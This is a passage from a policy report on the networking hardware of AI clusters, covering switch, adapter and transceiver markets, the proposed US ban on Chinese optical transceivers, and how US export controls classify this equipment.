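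The ranking changes when only AI clusters are counted. Market researchers call the network that joins accelerators the back-end network, and the network that connects servers to storage and users the front-end network. Sales of Ethernet switches for back-end networks more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, as companies began using Ethernet in volume for scale-up networks too, according to Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-End Ethernet Sales More Than Double in 3Q2026* (2026). Shipments of 1.6-terabit-per-second ports passed one million, according to DIGITIMES's *全球AI後端乙太網路交換器3Q26銷售額倍增 1.6T出貨破百萬埠* (2026).

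Dell'Oro ranks Celestica as the largest supplier of Ethernet switches to AI clusters in the second quarter of 2026, followed by Nvidia, Arista and Cisco, according to Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks*. IDC's published highlights leave Celestica out. Morgan (2026) explains in *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking* that IDC has stopped discussing contract manufacturers in its announcements, so he has to estimate their sales. A list of companies to regulate that included only IDC's named vendors would therefore omit Celestica.

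Celestica and Nvidia together held half of the market for Ethernet switches in AI clusters in 2025, according to a Dell'Oro announcement carried by Telecom Ramblings. Ethernet accounted for more than two thirds of switch sales in AI clusters that year. Most of the rest was InfiniBand, and Nvidia sells almost all InfiniBand switches, so its share of all switches in AI clusters is larger than its share of the Ethernet ones.

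China Galaxy calls Broadcom the undisputed leader in switch chips but does not give its market share. Based on IDC's figures, Nvidia, Cisco and Huawei, which mostly use their own chips, together have 39 to 48 percent of data center switch revenue. The remaining 52 to 61 percent belongs mostly to companies that buy their chips, mainly from Broadcom. Broadcom's chips are therefore probably in about half of the world's data center Ethernet switches by value. This rough estimate could be too high because Marvell has some of this business, or too low because Broadcom also supplies chips for some Cisco switches.

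### Adapters and optical circuit switches

IDC's switch figures do not include adapters. Nvidia is the leading supplier of adapters to AI clusters, with two product lines. ConnectX is a plain network adapter, while BlueField adds processor cores that handle storage and security in place of the server's main processor. Nvidia acquired both lines, along with its Quantum and Spectrum switches, when it bought the Israeli company Mellanox in 2020. An Nvidia reference design specifies Nvidia adapters, so a customer who follows it buys the GPU, the adapter and the switch from Nvidia.

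Broadcom and AMD also sell adapters for AI clusters, and OpenAI and Microsoft use both companies' adapters alongside Nvidia's. Amazon designs its own adapters, the Nitro cards, and Google developed one with Intel. Amazon and Google use these in their own data centers and do not sell them to other cloud companies, so a control on adapter exports would hardly affect them.

An adapter is also easier to design than a switch chip. An 800-gigabit adapter handles less than a hundredth of the traffic of a Tomahawk 6 and serves one or a few machines, while the switch chip has to move data among hundreds of ports at once. More companies can make adapters. A control on them would also have to cover far more units, since most AI clusters have at least one adapter per accelerator.

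The market for optical circuit switches is younger and smaller. Google designs its own. The American companies Lumentum and Coherent sell them to other data center owners. Lumentum's switches use tilting mirrors, and Coherent's use liquid crystals. Huber+Suhner of Switzerland sells piezoelectric switches under the Polatis name, and the American company Telescent sells robotic patch panels. Most of these devices can be made without an advanced chip factory, because a mirror that steers a beam of light is thousands of times wider than a transistor. There are only a handful of suppliers today, but a regulator could do little to stop new ones from appearing elsewhere.

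### The shared dependence on TSMC

Broadcom, Nvidia, Cisco, Marvell and AMD compete to design chips, but none has its own factory for advanced chips, and all rely on TSMC to make them. TSMC makes each new generation of switch chips on much the same processes as AI accelerators. The industry labels these processes, or generations of manufacturing technology, in nanometers, and a smaller number means that more transistors fit on a chip.

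| TSMC process | Network chips | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | Nvidia Quantum-2 (InfiniBand switch), Nvidia ConnectX-7 (adapter) | Nvidia A100 |
| 5 nm and its 4N variants | Broadcom Tomahawk 5, Cisco Silicon One G200, Nvidia Spectrum-4 | Nvidia H100, Nvidia B200 |
| 3 nm | Broadcom Tomahawk 6 | Nvidia Rubin |

Switch chips use little of this capacity. Nvidia's largest DGX B300 design has 384 switches for 8,192 GPUs. Each switch has one Spectrum-4 chip with about 100 billion transistors, and each GPU has 208 billion. The switch chips therefore contain about 2 percent as many transistors as the GPUs. Counting the adapters and NVLink switch chips as well would raise this figure, but accelerators would still take most of the capacity.

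TSMC can therefore make enough switch chips for a cluster by making slightly fewer accelerators. Any other manufacturer with a limited supply of advanced wafers could do the same if its process were good enough for both. A government that can stop TSMC from making chips for a particular customer can already stop it from making that customer's accelerators, so restricting the manufacture of network chips adds almost nothing to the control that governments have over AI chips. Network chips could matter more as a separate control once a buyer already has accelerators or can get them from somewhere other than TSMC.

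### Shortages and lead times

Network equipment was scarce throughout 2026. Arista's quarterly revenue passed $3 billion for the first time in the second quarter, and its managers said that supply, not demand, was limiting sales. 赵颖 reports in *Arista Q2业绩超预期并大幅上调指引* that the shortage could last until 2028 and that Arista is committing to purchases several years ahead. But the same results also showed some signs that supply was improving, according to *Arista hits first $3B quarter as AI networking demand continues* (Cooney, 2026). Sameh Boujelbene, a vice president at Dell'Oro, told Lightwave that she expected supply to limit the market for at least another one to two years.

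The brokerage China Galaxy says buyers outside Broadcom's home market wait more than a year for its switch chips, and expects sales of data center switch chips to grow by 86 percent in 2026. It attributes the bottleneck partly to Nvidia now releasing a new accelerator every year, while switch chips take two years to double in capacity. China Galaxy had a reason to stress the shortage, because it was recommending shares in Chinese companies that hope to replace Broadcom, but Arista's and Dell'Oro's accounts also suggest a shortage.

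Prices have also risen. Morgan thinks a good part of the growth in Ethernet revenue comes from more expensive components, especially memory, and IDC finds the same for the switches that offices buy. So the number of switches sold has probably grown more slowly than revenue.

A company with more orders than it can fill loses little revenue when its government closes one market, because it can sell the same switches to other customers. Lost sales would be harder to replace once supply caught up, so an export control that companies accepted in 2026 could meet much stronger opposition in 2029.

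### What a regulator gains from concentration

A regulator benefits most from concentration at the chip stage. Broadcom, Nvidia, Cisco and Marvell know who buys their chips, and all four are American companies subject to US export law. The main exceptions are Huawei and a few other Chinese designers. If the United States wanted to put a reporting rule or a technical limit into new switch chips, it could cover most of the market outside China with the cooperation of just these four companies.

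Many more companies are involved once the chips are sold. When Broadcom launched Tomahawk 5 in 2022, it published endorsements from 20 companies, 13 of which make network equipment. They included Taiwanese contract manufacturers, the Finnish company Nokia, and H3C and Ruijie of China. Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent, which run some of China's largest data centers, also endorsed the chip. Equipment makers sell switches to distributors and resellers as well as to data centers, and used switches are resold, so Broadcom can know which manufacturer bought a chip without knowing where the finished switch went.

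Most switches are also used outside AI clusters. Offices and campuses bought about $5.4 billion of the $15.4 billion of Ethernet switches sold in early 2026. Lightwave reports that data center spending on back-end switches overtook spending on front-end switches only in the second quarter. Back-end networks therefore account for very roughly a third of all Ethernet switch sales, so a licence requirement for every Ethernet switch would affect about twice as much other business as AI business.

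A speed threshold would exclude most office equipment. Switches with 800-gigabit ports accounted for 35.8 percent of data center switch revenue in the first quarter, according to IDC. But cloud companies also use fast switches for storage and video, and with each new generation, more ordinary traffic runs on equipment above any fixed threshold. Advanced AI chips are easier to single out because few customers buy them for anything except AI.

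### Transceivers

Counterpoint Research estimates that Chinese companies have about two thirds of the world market for optical transceivers, according to *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

Zhongji Innolight is the largest supplier of data center transceivers, with about 27 percent of the market, according to Electronics360. Innolight comes first and Eoptolink second in the research firm LightCounting's ranking for 2025, and Chinese companies take seven of the top ten places, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026). Many of these transceivers reach data centers under other brands. The component distributor Fusion Worldwide estimates that Innolight and Eoptolink make roughly 60 percent of the 800-gigabit transceivers that Nvidia supplies. A distributor's blog is weak evidence for an exact number, but the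 estimate is plausible given the two companies' position in the wider market.

Coherent and Lumentum, the main American competitors, are too small to replace the Chinese suppliers, according to a Foundation for American Innovation report cited by AsiaOne. Counterpoint estimates that replacing those suppliers would take 12 to 24 months, according to Fusion Worldwide, while the research firm Cignal AI estimates several years, according to Guancha.

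Even with Chinese suppliers included, demand for fast optical transceivers for data centers exceeds supply by roughly 30 percent, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler's CAPEX*. If Chinese companies make two thirds of the supply, all other suppliers can meet only about a quarter of world demand (a third divided by 1.3). American data centers could outbid others for that quarter, but they are the largest buyers, so it might not be enough for them.

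China and the United States depend on each other even for the parts of a single transceiver. A fast Chinese module usually contains a signal-processing chip that TSMC makes for Marvell or Broadcom, and often lasers from American or Japanese companies. Many of those lasers use indium phosphide, a compound semiconductor. China produces about 70 percent of the world's refined indium, according to Fusion Worldwide, and since February 2025 it has required licences to export indium phosphide. A transceiver maker outside China may therefore still need Chinese material.

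### The proposed American ban

In August 2026, Reuters reported that the Trump administration was preparing to ban imports of new models of Chinese optical transceivers. *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech* (Morales, 2026) reported that the White House wanted the restrictions in place before the end of the year. Officials feared that China could use the devices to steal data, install malware or disrupt data centers. Fusion Worldwide notes that there is no publicly confirmed case of data access involving a Chinese transceiver supplier.

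In mid-November, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, was still planning the ban and had said nothing about it publicly, according to AsiaOne.

The FCC would probably use its Covered List, a public list of communications equipment that the government considers an unacceptable security risk. Most electronic devices that emit radio-frequency energy need FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell them, and equipment on the list cannot get it. Arnold & Porter's *The FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026) explains that the FCC can add an item only after national security agencies determine that the equipment is a threat.

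The FCC's list originally named companies, such as Huawei and ZTE. In December 2025 the FCC also began listing whole categories of foreign-made equipment. It started with drones, then added consumer routers in March 2026 and power inverters and robots in July. The router entry covers devices meant mainly for homes, as Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* explains, so it does not affect data center switches.

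Arnold & Porter expect that a transceiver ban following the same pattern would depend on where a device is made, not on who owns the manufacturer. It would cover an American company's transceiver if it were assembled in Malaysia. Companies could apply for conditional approval, which would let them keep importing while they move production to the United States. Models already authorized would probably stay legal.

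The reports, however, describe a ban on Chinese transceivers, and the trade publication I-Connect007 points out that officials have not settled what counts as a Chinese manufacturer. They could go by the company's nationality, whether it is on the Covered List, or where its factory is. Innolight and Eoptolink also have factories in Thailand, which would be free to supply American data centers if the rule covered only goods made in China.

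Several related measures are already in force, but none of them stops a data center from buying Innolight's transceivers:

| Date | Measure | Effect on Chinese transceivers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The FCC votes to refuse new approvals for devices with parts from companies on the Covered List | None for suppliers not on the list |
| June 2026 | The Pentagon adds Innolight to its list of Chinese military companies | No general import ban |
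| June 26, 2026 | The FCC bars imports of all equipment from companies on the Covered List, including older approved models | None for suppliers not on the list |
| September 2026 | DIGITIMES reports updated FCC rules on parts that contain logic chips | Transceivers escape |

The Star's *Trump administration proposes expanding Chinese tech gear crackdown* (2026) describes the October vote, which the Chinese camera maker Hikvision challenged in court. The FCC had also asked for comments on blocking devices with other kinds of parts, including semiconductors and optical transceivers, according to Policy Risk's *FCC Proposes Rules to Block Risky Foreign Telecom Gear*. The June import rule closed a loophole that had let listed companies keep selling models approved before their listing, according to FDD's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026). The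 September rules apply to certain logic-bearing components made by companies on the list, Lee and Cheng (2026) report in *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*. Innolight denies the Pentagon's designation.

Microsoft and other companies have lobbied against the transceiver ban. A few weeks after the first report, they met officials from the White House science office and the National Security Council to warn about supplies. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, a lobbying group, told Reuters that many cloud companies had already bought their AI chips and that the chips could sit idle without transceivers to connect them.

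Miller speaks for companies that want to keep buying Chinese parts, but the point has some independent support. In late October, Microsoft disclosed that some computing capacity it rents from other companies would arrive late. According to Guancha, Microsoft had asked for network upgrades to run newer models, and the suppliers' existing equipment could not meet the request. Missing network parts can evidently delay the use of accelerators, at least for a while.

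The administration may settle for a much weaker ban. AsiaOne reports that officials are considering a threshold of 3.2 terabits per second, which would exempt the 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit transceivers that data centers now use. Morgan Stanley does not expect manufacturers to increase production of 3.2-terabit transceivers until 2028, or data centers to install them widely until 2029, so American manufacturers would have about two years to expand.

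Some members of Congress want to move faster. In September, lawmakers from both parties introduced a bill to keep Chinese transceivers out of sensitive federal systems. The House Select Committee on China has also urged the FCC to go ahead with the wider ban. The bill would cover only a small part of the market, because private companies own most of the large AI clusters.

China could also cut off the supply, perhaps in response to American controls on switches. Its exporters would lose sales to some of their best customers, and the United States could withhold the signal-processing chips they need. But the American data centers now under construction would have few other suppliers.

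## How does export law classify them today?

American export law treats most of an AI cluster's network as ordinary telecommunications equipment. Switches, adapters and optical circuit switches fall mainly under entries that carry only anti-terrorism controls, so a company can usually sell them to a private buyer in China without a licence, whereas the accelerators they connect need one. However, an older entry for equipment that links computers together may control some switches more strictly, and other rules depend on the buyer and the intended use.

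### Entries with only anti-terrorism controls

The main entry is 5A991, which covers telecommunications equipment that a stricter entry, 5A001, does not. Its August 2026 text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists packet switches and routers with ports faster than 33 megabits per second. An 800-gigabit port is about 24,000 times that speed, but a gigabit port is also far above the threshold, so the entry puts a switch for a 100,000-GPU cluster in the same class as an ordinary office switch.

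5A991 also lists "optical switching", which the regulations define as routing or switching signals in optical form without converting them into electrical ones. This is what an optical circuit switch does. Other paragraphs of the entry cover adapters, as equipment that contains a network interface faster than 33 megabits per second, and transceivers, as digital transmission equipment faster than 45 megabits per second. The entry also covers single-mode fiber cable more than 50 meters long.

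Switch chips sold on their own may fall under 3A991.p in the electronics category, which covers chips, not specified elsewhere, that move at least 150 gigabytes per second in and out, counting both directions but excluding traffic to ordinary working memory. Counted this way, Tomahawk 6 moves 25,600 gigabytes per second, and even the first Tomahawk, from 2014, moved 800. In the computer category, 4A994.j covers equipment specially designed to connect computers externally at more than 80 megabytes per second, a rate below what a gigabit Ethernet port can carry. 3A991 and 4A994 have the same single reason for control as 5A991, so which of the three applies makes no difference to an ordinary sale to China.

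The rules for optical switching are stricter about know-how than about equipment. Export law uses the word "technology" for the information needed to develop, make or use a product, such as blueprints and process instructions. 5E001.c.3 controls the technology for developing or producing optical switches that switch in less than one millisecond, for national security reasons. This includes the technology for guided-wave switches, which switch in nanoseconds. Palomar's mirrors take milliseconds, so the technology for a switch like Palomar falls under 5E991, which has only anti-terrorism controls.

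An American company could therefore sell a nanosecond optical switch to a Chinese data center without a licence, but would need one to send the design. The one-millisecond threshold also doesn't mark a difference that matters in a TPU pod, where slow switches work well.

### The entry for linking computers together

The entry closest to AI networking is 4A003.g. It covers equipment specially designed to aggregate the performance of digital computers through external connections that carry more than 2.0 gigabytes per second per link in one direction. It has a national security control, so a sale to China needs a licence. Exporters can use licence exception GBS for this equipment, but only for sales to a group of countries that does not include China.

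The speed threshold in 4A003.g is two gigabytes per second, or 16 gigabits per second. A 400-gigabit port is 25 times as fast and an 800-gigabit port is 50 times as fast, so every current AI switch exceeds that threshold. Whether 4A003.g applies to a switch therefore depends on the rest of the entry's wording.

The hardest term to interpret is "specially designed". Part 772 of the regulations defines it, roughly, as covering equipment whose development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the performance or functions in the entry. InfiniBand switches are the strongest candidates, because InfiniBand matured in supercomputing and its main purpose is to make many computers work as one. It is easier to argue that Ethernet switches fall outside the entry, since data centers use the same models for ordinary traffic. That argument is weaker for newer chips such as Tomahawk 6, which Broadcom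 promotes for connecting accelerators.

A note to the entry exempts four kinds of equipment: internal interconnections such as backplanes and buses, passive interconnections, "network access controllers" and "communication channel controllers". Adapters fall under the last term, which the eCFR defines as a physical interface that controls the flow of digital information and fits into a computer to give it communications access. (The definition of a network access controller fits adapters less well, because it describes machines that take turns on a shared cable, as in early Ethernet.) The strictest interconnect entry therefore does not cover adapters, even though they select the routes in OpenAI's and Microsoft's networks.

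An optical circuit switch is harder to classify. A manufacturer could call it passive because it adds no energy to the signal, but Palomar needs power to steer its mirrors. The case for calling a robotic patch panel passive is stronger, as it plugs and unplugs ordinary fibers. A manufacturer could also argue that optical circuit switches are not specially designed to combine computers, because Google first used them in a general data center network.

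NVLink switches may fall under the computer entries rather than the telecommunications ones. Under a note at the start of the computer category, units that directly interconnect the buses or channels of processors or main memory are not telecommunications equipment. Each NVLink connection in a GB200 rack carries 50 gigabytes per second in one direction, 25 times the limit in 4A003.g. Nvidia could argue that a switch inside a rack is an internal connection and therefore exempt, but this is harder to argue if one NVLink network extends over several racks.

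Chinese companies' equipment gives some indication of how exporters apply 4A003.g in practice. DeepSeek has run InfiniBand, and two Chinese switch makers endorsed Tomahawk 5 at its launch. This is consistent with exporters treating these products as lightly controlled but doesn't prove that they do, since a sale under a licence would look the same from outside.

Because the classification is uncertain, BIS could restrict sales of some switches to China without adding a new entry to the control list. It can issue a formal ruling on how to classify a product. If it ruled that InfiniBand switches, or Ethernet switches sold for AI clusters, are specially designed to aggregate computers, selling them to China would require a licence. Manufacturers would probably contest such a ruling for Ethernet switches, because the same models have many other uses.

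### Encryption

A switch or adapter can also fall under 5A002, which covers equipment that uses encryption to keep data confidential. The entry applies when the symmetric key is longer than 56 bits, as it is in any modern cipher. Items under 5A002 are controlled for national security, anti-terrorism and encryption reasons, so a sale to China needs a licence or a licence exception.

Most AI switches can fall outside this entry because a note to 5A002 excludes routers and switches that use encryption only for operation, administration or maintenance, such as protecting an administrator's connection, and that follow published or commercial standards. The exclusion does not cover switches that encrypt customers' traffic. Adapters that handle security, such as Nvidia's BlueField, are more likely than plain switches to fall under 5A002.

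Even then, an exporter can avoid needing a licence in several ways. An exception called ENC covers many encryption products once the manufacturer meets its filing requirements. Mass-market products move to 5A992.c, which has only anti-terrorism controls, but to qualify they must be on general sale and of interest to a wide range of individuals and businesses. An adapter sold at retail might qualify more easily than a $40,000 switch. A manufacturer can also ship equipment with its encryption locked, because 5A002 does not apply to functions that only a secure activation step can turn on. An all-reduce doesn't require encryption, so a Chinese buyer would lose little by accepting the locked version.

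### How manufacturers classify their products

Exporters classify their own products and can ask BIS for a ruling if they are unsure. NVIDIA publishes its classifications, along with any BIS ruling, through a part-number search and warns users not to take them as a guarantee. Broadcom similarly warns that the codes in its lookup service, *GoClass*, are its current interpretation of the rules.

An August 2023 *GoClass* entry classifies a single-port gigabit Ethernet chip under 5A991 and marks it "NL" for Germany, Malaysia and Singapore. "NL" probably means "not listed", meaning that the chip is not on those countries' control lists. The entry shows that Broadcom places at least one Ethernet chip in the telecommunications category instead of under 3A991.p. However, the chip is far simpler than a Tomahawk, so the entry is weak evidence of how Broadcom classifies its switch chips.

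### The contrast with AI chips

The entry for AI chips, 3A090, classifies them mainly by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of arithmetic speed. TPP is twice the chip's maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each input. A data center chip falls under 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP per square millimeter of advanced silicon) is at least 5.92. 3A090.b covers a band of weaker chips.

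A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800. A switch chip moves data and does very little multiplication, so its TPP is near zero regardless of its bandwidth. An earlier version of 3A090 also set a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second for a chip's interconnect speed, but BIS removed it in 2023.

4A090 extends the control to any computer, assembly or component that contains such a chip. Some network equipment therefore already needs a licence because it comes inside a controlled product. For example, a whole GB200 rack falls under 4A090, including its NVLink switches and built-in adapters. The title of 4A090 also mentions "related equipment", but every item listed under it contains a controlled chip. A leaf switch shipped separately to the same customer is therefore still classified under its own entry.

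Several other entries have paragraphs ending in ".z" for products that combine their usual function with the performance of a controlled AI chip. One of these, 4A003.z.2, covers interconnect equipment. It would apply to a switch with a powerful accelerator built in, but not to a switch that is only very fast.

The US controls exports of AI chips to China for reasons of regional stability. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance of May 31, 2026, in which BIS confirmed that subsidiaries of companies based in China need a licence for these chips wherever the subsidiaries operate. (D:5 is the group of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China.) However, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia can normally buy 5A991 switches without a licence.

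The US government can still approve exports that require a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from January, moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The licence system lets the government see and decide on each sale of AI chips, an opportunity it doesn't have with ordinary sales of switches.

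### Rules about buyers and uses

Other rules can require a licence for equipment that would otherwise need none. The most important is the Entity List, which names companies and institutions that the US government considers a risk. For many of them, including Huawei, exporters need a licence for everything subject to American export law. Broadcom could therefore sell a switch chip to a Chinese cloud company without a licence but would need one to sell the same chip to Huawei.

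American export law does not automatically cover goods made abroad, and TSMC makes most switch chips in Taiwan. Foreign direct product rules extend the law to some foreign-made goods that are produced with American technology, software or tools. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the agency applied one of these rules in October 2023 to 13 Chinese entities involved in developing advanced computing chips. For those 13, the rule can cover a switch made in Taiwan.

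A listed company can try to buy through a subsidiary that is not on the list. BIS issued a rule on September 30, 2025 to extend the restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, but suspended it from November 10, 2025 until November 9, 2026, and may extend the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Without the affiliates rule, an exporter mainly checks whether the buyer's own name is on the list. The restrictions also depend on the seller knowing who the final user is, and network equipment often passes through contract manufacturers, distributors and resellers before reaching that user.

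Section 744.21 of the regulations covers military buyers. Marvell's *Export Import* warns customers that products with certain ECCNs, including 3A991, 4A994 and 5A991, may need a licence for military end users and uses. The rule therefore covers nearly all the network equipment for a Chinese military data center.

The rule on supercomputers is more relevant to large AI clusters. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced end-use controls on supercomputers in October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The regulations define a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of double-precision performance, or 200 of single-precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. About 3,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach the single-precision threshold, so a large AI cluster easily qualifies.

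An exporter needs a licence to supply certain products if it knows they will go into a supercomputer in China. Section 744.23 lists those products by ECCN. The list includes chips under 3A991 and computer equipment under 4A003 and 4A994, but not 5A991.

The choice among the lightly controlled entries therefore matters in practice. A manufacturer needs a licence to sell a switch for a Chinese supercomputer if it classifies the switch as equipment for connecting computers, under 4A994.j, but not if it classifies it as telecommunications equipment, under 5A991. Switch chips sold for the same use likewise need a licence under 3A991.p but not under 5A991. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to choose 5A991, and good grounds for doing so, since it lists packet switches by name. BIS could close this gap by adding 5A991 to the products in section 744.23. That would be a smaller change than requiring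 a licence for all fast switches, because it wouldn't affect offices and ordinary data centers.

BIS can also write to a company and require a licence for a particular product or buyer, as it did in April 2025 with Nvidia's H20, an AI chip for the Chinese market. Because few companies design switch chips, a handful of letters could restrict much of the supply before BIS wrote a general rule.

### Switch chips designed in China

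A Chinese company that wants TSMC to make a switch chip it designed faces much stricter rules than one that buys a switch chip from Broadcom. The difference comes from the foundry presumption, which BIS introduced in January 2025. It requires chip factories, and companies that package and test chips, to presume that advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a unless specific evidence shows otherwise. BIS adopted it after finding that some customers misrepresented AI chips to the factories making them, and that a factory could not always work out a chip's performance from its design.

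The presumption covers logic chips made on processes of 16 or 14 nanometers and below, and those with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors, which all leading chips use. It also applies to chips that do something other than AI arithmetic. Every current high-end switch chip is made on a 7-nanometer or more advanced process, so the presumption initially applies to all of them.

Under the January 2025 rule, as it stood in August 2026, a factory could overcome the presumption in three ways:

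- An approved or authorized designer states the chip's TPP and performance density, and they are below the thresholds.
- The factory packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, and confirms a low enough transistor count.
- An approved packaging company confirms the transistor count.

The first route is easy for American designers. The Bureau of Industry and Security put Broadcom, Cisco, Marvell, Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft on its original list of approved designers, so Broadcom can simply state that a Tomahawk has almost no processing performance. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China cannot be approved or authorized designers, so the factory may not rely on the same statement from such a company, even if the statement is true.

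The remaining test is the transistor count, which is limited to 30 billion for the finished chip. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI accelerators use, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Nvidia's Spectrum-4, with a capacity of 51.2 terabits per second, has about 100 billion transistors, so the rule would not have allowed a Chinese designer to use TSMC for a similar chip. If transistor counts grow roughly in proportion to capacity, a 12.8-terabit chip, about two generations behind Spectrum-4, would have about 25 billion and could have been made there.

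BIS has since narrowed that opening. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a November 2026 rule restricts how factories can overcome the presumption for designers that are neither approved nor authorized, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. The rule is clearly aimed at Chinese designers, so even a modest switch chip may now need a licence.

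A Chinese switch maker can buy Tomahawk 6, one of the most capable switch chips available, but needs a licence to have TSMC make an equivalent. The licence requirement protects American designers' sales in China and slows Chinese competitors, but it does little to limit the networks that Chinese data centers can build while the American chips remain on sale. It would matter much more if the United States blocked those sales.

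### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers

The same November rule regulates foreign data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore train a model in another country on chips it could not legally import.

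BIS filed the rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. Under the new section 744.24, an exporter needs a licence to send controlled AI hardware to a data center anywhere if it knows the site will provide companies based in China, or another embargoed country, with more than 12 million TPP in total. That equals 2,500 chips at the 4,800 TPP threshold, or about 760 H100s. Data centers that already provided this much before the rule came out have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

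The rule does not cover separate network equipment. Morrison Foerster lists the covered items as 3A090 (except high-bandwidth memory), 4A090, related .z items, and the associated software and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) likewise refers to chips and servers. Neither list includes switches and adapters classified under 5A991. A data center in Malaysia that failed to get a licence for more accelerators could still buy any number of switches to connect the ones it already had.

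Network connections affect whether an operator reaches the threshold, because the 12 million TPP can be at one data center or spread across "linked data centers". These are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing 5,000 chips among ten connected buildings. BIS does not license the equipment that connects the sites, but to apply this test it has to find out how they are connected.

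The November rule also changed which destinations require a licence for AI chips. The August text still required one for sales to every country under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, although BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. BIS has now formally withdrawn most of it. According to Morrison Foerster, the agency has restored the earlier licence requirements for several groups of higher-risk countries and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies there. Sales to China required a licence under both versions. The public can comment until January 19, 2027. The law firms' summaries mention no change to the entries for network equipment.

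### Classification by device

The table applies these rules to a private buyer in China that is not on any restricted list, has no military role and is not building a supercomputer. The classifications are based on the wording of the control list and are not official rulings on particular products.

| Device or technology | ECCN | Reason for control | Licence for China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet switch | 5A991; 4A003.g if specially designed to aggregate computers | AT; NS and AT under 4A003.g | No; yes under 4A003.g |
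| InfiniBand switch | 5A991 or 4A003.g (a stronger case than for Ethernet) | AT; NS and AT under 4A003.g | No; yes under 4A003.g |
| NVLink switch, sold separately | 4A994.j or 4A003.g | AT; NS and AT under 4A003.g | No; yes under 4A003.g |
| NVLink switch inside a rack of controlled AI chips | 4A090, as part of the rack | RS and AT | Yes |
| Switch chip from an American designer | 5A991 or 3A991.p | AT | No |
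| Advanced switch chip that TSMC makes for a Chinese designer | presumed 3A090.a | RS and AT | Yes, unless TSMC overcomes the presumption |
| Adapter | 5A991 | AT | No |
| Switch or adapter that encrypts traffic | 5A002; 5A992.c if mass-market | NS, AT and encryption; AT under 5A992.c | Yes under 5A002, unless an exception applies; no under 5A992.c |
| Optical circuit switch | 5A991; 4A003.g is possible but less likely | AT; NS and AT under 4A003.g | No; yes under 4A003.g |
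| Technology for optical switches faster than 1 millisecond | 5E001.c.3 | NS and AT | Yes |
| Technology for slower optical switches | 5E991 | AT | No |
| Transceiver | 5A991 | AT | No |
| Advanced AI chip | 3A090 | RS and AT | Yes |
| Server with advanced AI chips | 4A090 | RS and AT | Yes |

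## What did earlier rules on interconnect achieve?

The United States has restricted interconnect, the links that let many processors work as one machine, at least twice: in the supercomputer rules of the 1990s and 2000s, and on AI chips from October 2022 to October 2023. Neither set of rules did much to limit what Chinese buyers could build. The supercomputer rules exempted the networks that ordinary clusters used, because officials saw no practical way to stop other countries from building such clusters. When officials later capped the speed of the links on AI chips, Nvidia sold chips with slower links, and DeepSeek used those chips to train one of the best models of 2024. But neither set of rules made a serious attempt to keep switches and adapters out of China, so they are weaker evidence about a control on that equipment than they may seem.

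### Interconnect in the supercomputer rules

The 2001 edition of *Category 4*, the computer section of the Commerce Control List, had two entries for equipment that connects computers. Entry 4A003.g placed a national security control on equipment "specially designed to provide external interconnection" at more than 1.25 gigabytes per second, the speed of a 10-gigabit Ethernet port. Entry 4A994.j covered slower equipment, down to 80 megabytes per second, and had only an anti-terrorism control. Both entries exempted adapters, as they do now.

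The control on the faster equipment was weak in practice because exporters could use two licence exceptions. One, GBS, still exists and does not cover China. The other, CIV, covered civil users in a group of countries that included China, so a Chinese company with a civil use for a fast interconnect could generally buy it without a licence. The 2008 edition of *Category 4* had the same two speed thresholds and the same two exceptions. BIS abolished CIV in 2020, so 4A003.g is now stricter toward China on paper.

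BIS raised the limits on computers much faster than the limit on interconnect. The main limit for computers rose from 6,500 million theoretical operations per second in 2001 to 190,000 million by early 2006, or 29 times as high. The interconnect limit in 4A003.g stayed at 1.25 gigabytes per second over that period and is 2.0 today.

Interconnect also affected how exporters rated a whole computer. Until 2006 they used a formula, composite theoretical performance (CTP), that added up the speeds of a computer's processors but gave each successive group less weight. The second to 32nd processors counted at 75 percent of their speed, and those beyond the 256th at 30 percent. If the processors did not share memory, links slower than 20 megabytes per second could reduce the weights further. With fast enough links, 1,024 identical processors were rated at about 360 times the speed of one.

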